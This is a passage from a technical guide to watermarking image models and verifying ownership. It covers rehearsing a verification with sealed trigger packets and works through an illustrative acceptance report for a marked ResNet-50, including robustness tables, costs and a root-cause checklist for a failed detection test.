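A dispute may arise years after release, when the engineer who embedded the mark has left. In the rehearsal, the verifier should therefore work only from a sealed packet containing the triggers, the expected answers, the threshold and written instructions. The company gives the verifier ten models under neutral names, for example four modified copies of the marked model and six independent models, without saying how many are copies. Each wrong verdict, and each question the verifier has to ask, points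 to a gap in the instructions.

During testing, the verifier should have no more access than a real one would. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024), a trusted authority receives the trigger set and a cryptographic key from the owner and sees only the suspect model's labels or its highest probabilities. Szyller and colleagues give the judge the suspect model itself, and the judge checks that it gives the same answers to the triggers as the live service. This catches a suspect who hands over a different model. A service that resizes pictures differently might fail the check even if it runs the same model, so the parties should agree beforehand on how many answers may differ.

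The rehearsal should also test the pass rule. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) has the claimant reveal the ten secret questions, the replies and the hash function, and accepts the claim if two of the ten answers match. With 256 possible replies, a model that picked among them at random would pass about once in 1,500 tries. The real rate is probably lower, because an independent model would rarely give any of these replies. Requiring four matches would lower the cautious estimate to below one in a million, and a newly marked model would still pass easily.

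Finally, the verifier should recompute the hashes of the model and the triggers and compare them with the registered ones. Shao and colleagues note that no trusted institution yet registers such evidence, and suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could do so. Until one does, the company needs a public time-stamping service that is likely to outlast the licences.

### An illustrative acceptance report

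Every number in this example is illustrative. The company has trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 100 hours. It then trains the finished network on 100 abstract trigger pictures with random labels, and writes a different 256-bit message into the weights of each of 12 customer copies. It repeats the embedding on two more networks trained from different random seeds.

| Seed (illustrative) | Unmarked accuracy | Marked accuracy | Embedding loss in points |
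|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (to be shipped) | 76.12% | 75.96% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 75.94% | 75.83% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 76.21% | 76.02% | 0.19 |

The drop in accuracy is similar for all three seeds. Among the 12 copies of the first network, the worst loses 0.22 points. The upper end of the 95% interval for that loss is 0.40 points, based on an image-by-image comparison with the unmarked model. Accuracy has not collapsed on any class.

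The company then sends the triggers to 30 independent ImageNet networks. The highest score is 2 matches out of 100. Using 2% as the match probability in the binomial formula, instead of the 0.1% expected by chance, gives a threshold of 12 matches and a false-positive probability of about 8 in 10 million. The company records the threshold before it modifies any copy.

The company fine-tunes on new pictures of the same 1,000 classes, so it keeps the existing output layer. Each row of the next table covers 12 copies.

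| Handling (illustrative) | Average accuracy | Fewest trigger matches | Copies below 12 matches | Most wrong bits of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 bits per weight | 75.8% | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits per weight | 73.9% | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Half of the weights pruned | 74.6% | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, a tenth of the original epochs | 76.0% | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, half of the original epochs | 75.7% | 8 | 3 | 6 |

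Embedding the triggers adds 1.6 hours of training, and the 12 messages take 0.4 hours each, for a total of 6.4 hours. Testing takes 920 hours. Fine-tuning each of 12 copies once for 10 hours and once for 50 hours takes 720, and the two additional seeds take 200. At the 2021 price of $0.43 per hour, testing costs about $400.

| Specification line | Limit | Result (illustrative) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
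| Performance impact | Upper end of the interval at most 0.5 points | 0.40 points | Pass |
| Detection | 0 of 60 modified copies missed | 3 of 60 missed | **Fail** |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 independent models, and a chance match below one in a million | 0 of 30, and 8 in 10 million | Pass |
| Decoding | At most 25 wrong bits, and the correct customer in all 60 | 6 wrong bits, and 60 of 60 correct | Pass |
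| Processing cost | 1 hour to write a message, 10 minutes to check a suspect | Upper limits of the mean: 26 minutes and 4 minutes | Pass |

The classifier fails because three copies match only 8, 10 and 11 triggers, below the threshold of 12. The company postpones the rehearsal because the file will change. If independent models matched triggers only by chance, even 8 matches would be overwhelming evidence of copying. If the company thinks that 12 is too strict, it has to test a lower threshold on new independent models, rather than lower it to make this result pass.

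It looks for the cause in this order, with the cheapest checks first:

1. **The test setup.** The company sends the triggers to the unmodified copies through the same software. Fewer than 100 matches would point to a different resizing step or a changed order of classes. All the copies score 100.
2. **The handling.** The company reads the fine-tuning logs. A learning rate above the one in the specification would make the test invalid. The rate is correct, and the copies are still accurate enough to sell.
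3. **The normalisation statistics.** Many image networks rescale their signals with averages collected during training, and Gan and colleagues found that these averages differ clearly between ordinary pictures and triggers. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures can shift them away from the triggers. The company puts the old averages back into the worst copy, which then matches 10 triggers instead of 8, so they explain little of the loss.
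4. **Chance in fine-tuning.** The failed copies share their triggers and starting network with the nine that passed. The company repeats the long fine-tuning on four copies with new random seeds, which takes 200 hours. One of them fails, so the weakness is real.
5. **The embedding.** The company had added the triggers to a finished network, and such marks tend to fade faster than those trained in from the start, as Adi and colleagues found.

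After the last check, the company has two remedies. It can train the finished network longer on the triggers, which takes a few hours but may reduce accuracy, or train a new network with the triggers from the start, which takes at least 100 hours. It tries the first and repeats the long fine-tuning on all 12 copies before any other handling test. The parameter message survived every test, but the company still needs working triggers to check online services.
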